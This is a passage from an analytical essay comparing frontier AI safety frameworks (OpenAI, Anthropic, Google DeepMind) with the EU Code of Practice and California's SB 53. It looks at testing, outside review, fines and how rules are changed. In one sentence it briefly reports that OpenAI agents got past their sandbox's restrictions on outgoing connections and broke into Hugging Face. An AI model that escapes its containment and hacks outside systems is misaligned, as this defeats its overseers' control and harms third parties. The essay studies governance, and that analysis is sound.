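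The duty is narrower before internal use. Google reviews a safety case for large-scale internal deployment only if the model has reached an advanced level in AI research. Under this wording, a model whose only dangerous ability is hacking could go into wide internal use without that review. Yet OpenAI's break-in showed that hacking ability can cause harm long before release.

Google's security levels are recommendations. Google also warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. The warning did not include conditions like OpenAI's, which require OpenAI to announce any adjustment it makes in response to a rival and to remain more protective than that rival.

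### Europe's duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice explaining how developers can comply with the law. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

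The Code protects outside testing more than the companies' own policies do. A signatory must have independent evaluators test its model for each serious risk, with two exceptions: the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the company can't find anyone qualified. To use the second exception, the company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, so one that starts looking in the week of the launch doesn't qualify.

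Testers must also get enough time, given the risk and the testing method, and enough access to find out what the model can do. A company would struggle to justify allowing a few days for a study that normally takes weeks. But people can disagree about what counts as enough, and the company judges that first.

A developer may send the EU's AI Office its full report up to 15 working days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report before release. The regulator lets developers delay the paperwork but not the assessment. This is sensible, because finishing a report after launch does much less harm than finishing a test after launch.

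### California's duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

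These are mostly duties to publish. The duty to act is to follow the company's own framework, so a company can limit that duty by promising little. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, it could change a rule on Monday, release a model on Friday and explain the change three weeks later.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, that is less than 18 minutes of sales, while the maximum EU fine would be $900 million. If a week's delay would cost the company $50 million, only the European fine is large enough to make the delay cheaper. In California, the company probably has more to fear from publicity and from employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers.

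The reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were late, and such delays would now be hard to reconcile with SB 53's duty to publish on time. However, the law's definition of deployment excludes giving people a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company might still argue that a widely available "experimental" version needs no report yet.

### What the law changed at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. Because of the laws, it covers more than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths. It also brings back manipulation, which OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop assessing before release. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still thinks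 that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI commits in the document not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it says only that it "may" seek help from outside experts, which is weaker than the Code it signed. It will consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, unless it plans to release a more capable one within a month. A company that releases a model every month or so could use that exception repeatedly while customers kept using the older models.

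An accurate description of a safeguard also doesn't show that the safeguard works. The May document describes OpenAI's models as running in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. Less than two months later, agents got past those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

### Which safeguards the documents protect

In this comparison, "required" means the duty covers every model within the document's scope. "Conditional" means the duty applies only above some level of danger, only when practical, or only as one option among several. "Absent" means the document contains no specific duty.

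| Document | Tests | Outside review | Security | Monitoring | Staged release | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Required | Conditional | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Absent | Absent |
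| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Absent | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | Required | Required, with exceptions | Required | Required | Conditional | Absent |
| California SB 53 | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Absent | Absent |

California's entries are conditional because the law enforces whatever the developer has put in its own framework.

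The documents protect tests best, then security. None requires staged release or interpretability for every model. OpenAI mentions both only as ways a company might show that its safeguards are sufficient, so a team that could show this with another argument could drop either without breaking a rule.

This order partly reflects how easy it is to write a rule for each measure. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, but would find it much harder to check whether the company learned enough about a model's internal activity. Staged release also doesn't suit every model, since a small update to an old one may not need it.

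Tests are less protected than the table suggests, because most of these documents require a test but set no minimum duration. The companies' own policies therefore most firmly protect automated tests, which hurried companies nearly always kept anyway. The EU Code gives more protection to outside testing, and California's law gives more to reports.

### Independent ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. It used 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

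Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear capability threshold at which development must pause. A hurried team would find these parts the hardest to reinterpret, so a low score suggests that a framework may be weak under deadline pressure as well as untidily drafted.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, uses a broader method. For its December 2025 index, a panel of experts graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C.

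Both ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's first Critical model. SaferAI's method also rewards what a company has written down, which can differ from what it will do under pressure. Anthropic had the highest score, 35 per cent, for a framework that still contained its promise to pause.

### Rules that can change and rules that can bend

The best argument for flexible rules is that nobody knew in 2023 which safeguards the models of 2026 would need. A strict rule based on that year's knowledge might have made OpenAI spend its time on persuasion tests and safety drills instead of sealing its test environments. Karnofsky made this case when he urged companies to adopt rough policies early and revise them often. A company that can never relax a rule also has a reason to write weak ones. Early drafts can also help lawmakers. GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a basis for the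 laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

The argument against flexibility is that it loosens a promise to pause just when the promise starts to matter. A company can easily keep the promise while its safeguards are ready and it is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's clause give the company more leeway when its safeguards are late and a rival is close. If everyone keeps a rule only until it becomes hard to follow, we can infer little from it about how they will behave under a deadline.

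The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because learning rarely requires a company to weaken a rule in the month of a launch. A company could apply stricter rules immediately and delay weaker ones for, say, 60 days after publication. It could also keep the old rules for any model already in final testing. If Anthropic's May 2025 change had taken effect 60 days later, the old security standard would have applied until mid-July, and Anthropic would have had to meet it for Claude Opus 4 or postpone the launch.

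A waiting period would sometimes be too rigid. If criminals already had an equally strong model, a company might need to give its own model to defenders within days. Someone outside the company could have the power to allow that. A company could also drop its own waiting period when it became inconvenient. California could prevent this fairly easily by requiring developers to publish a weaker framework 30 days before it takes effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards.
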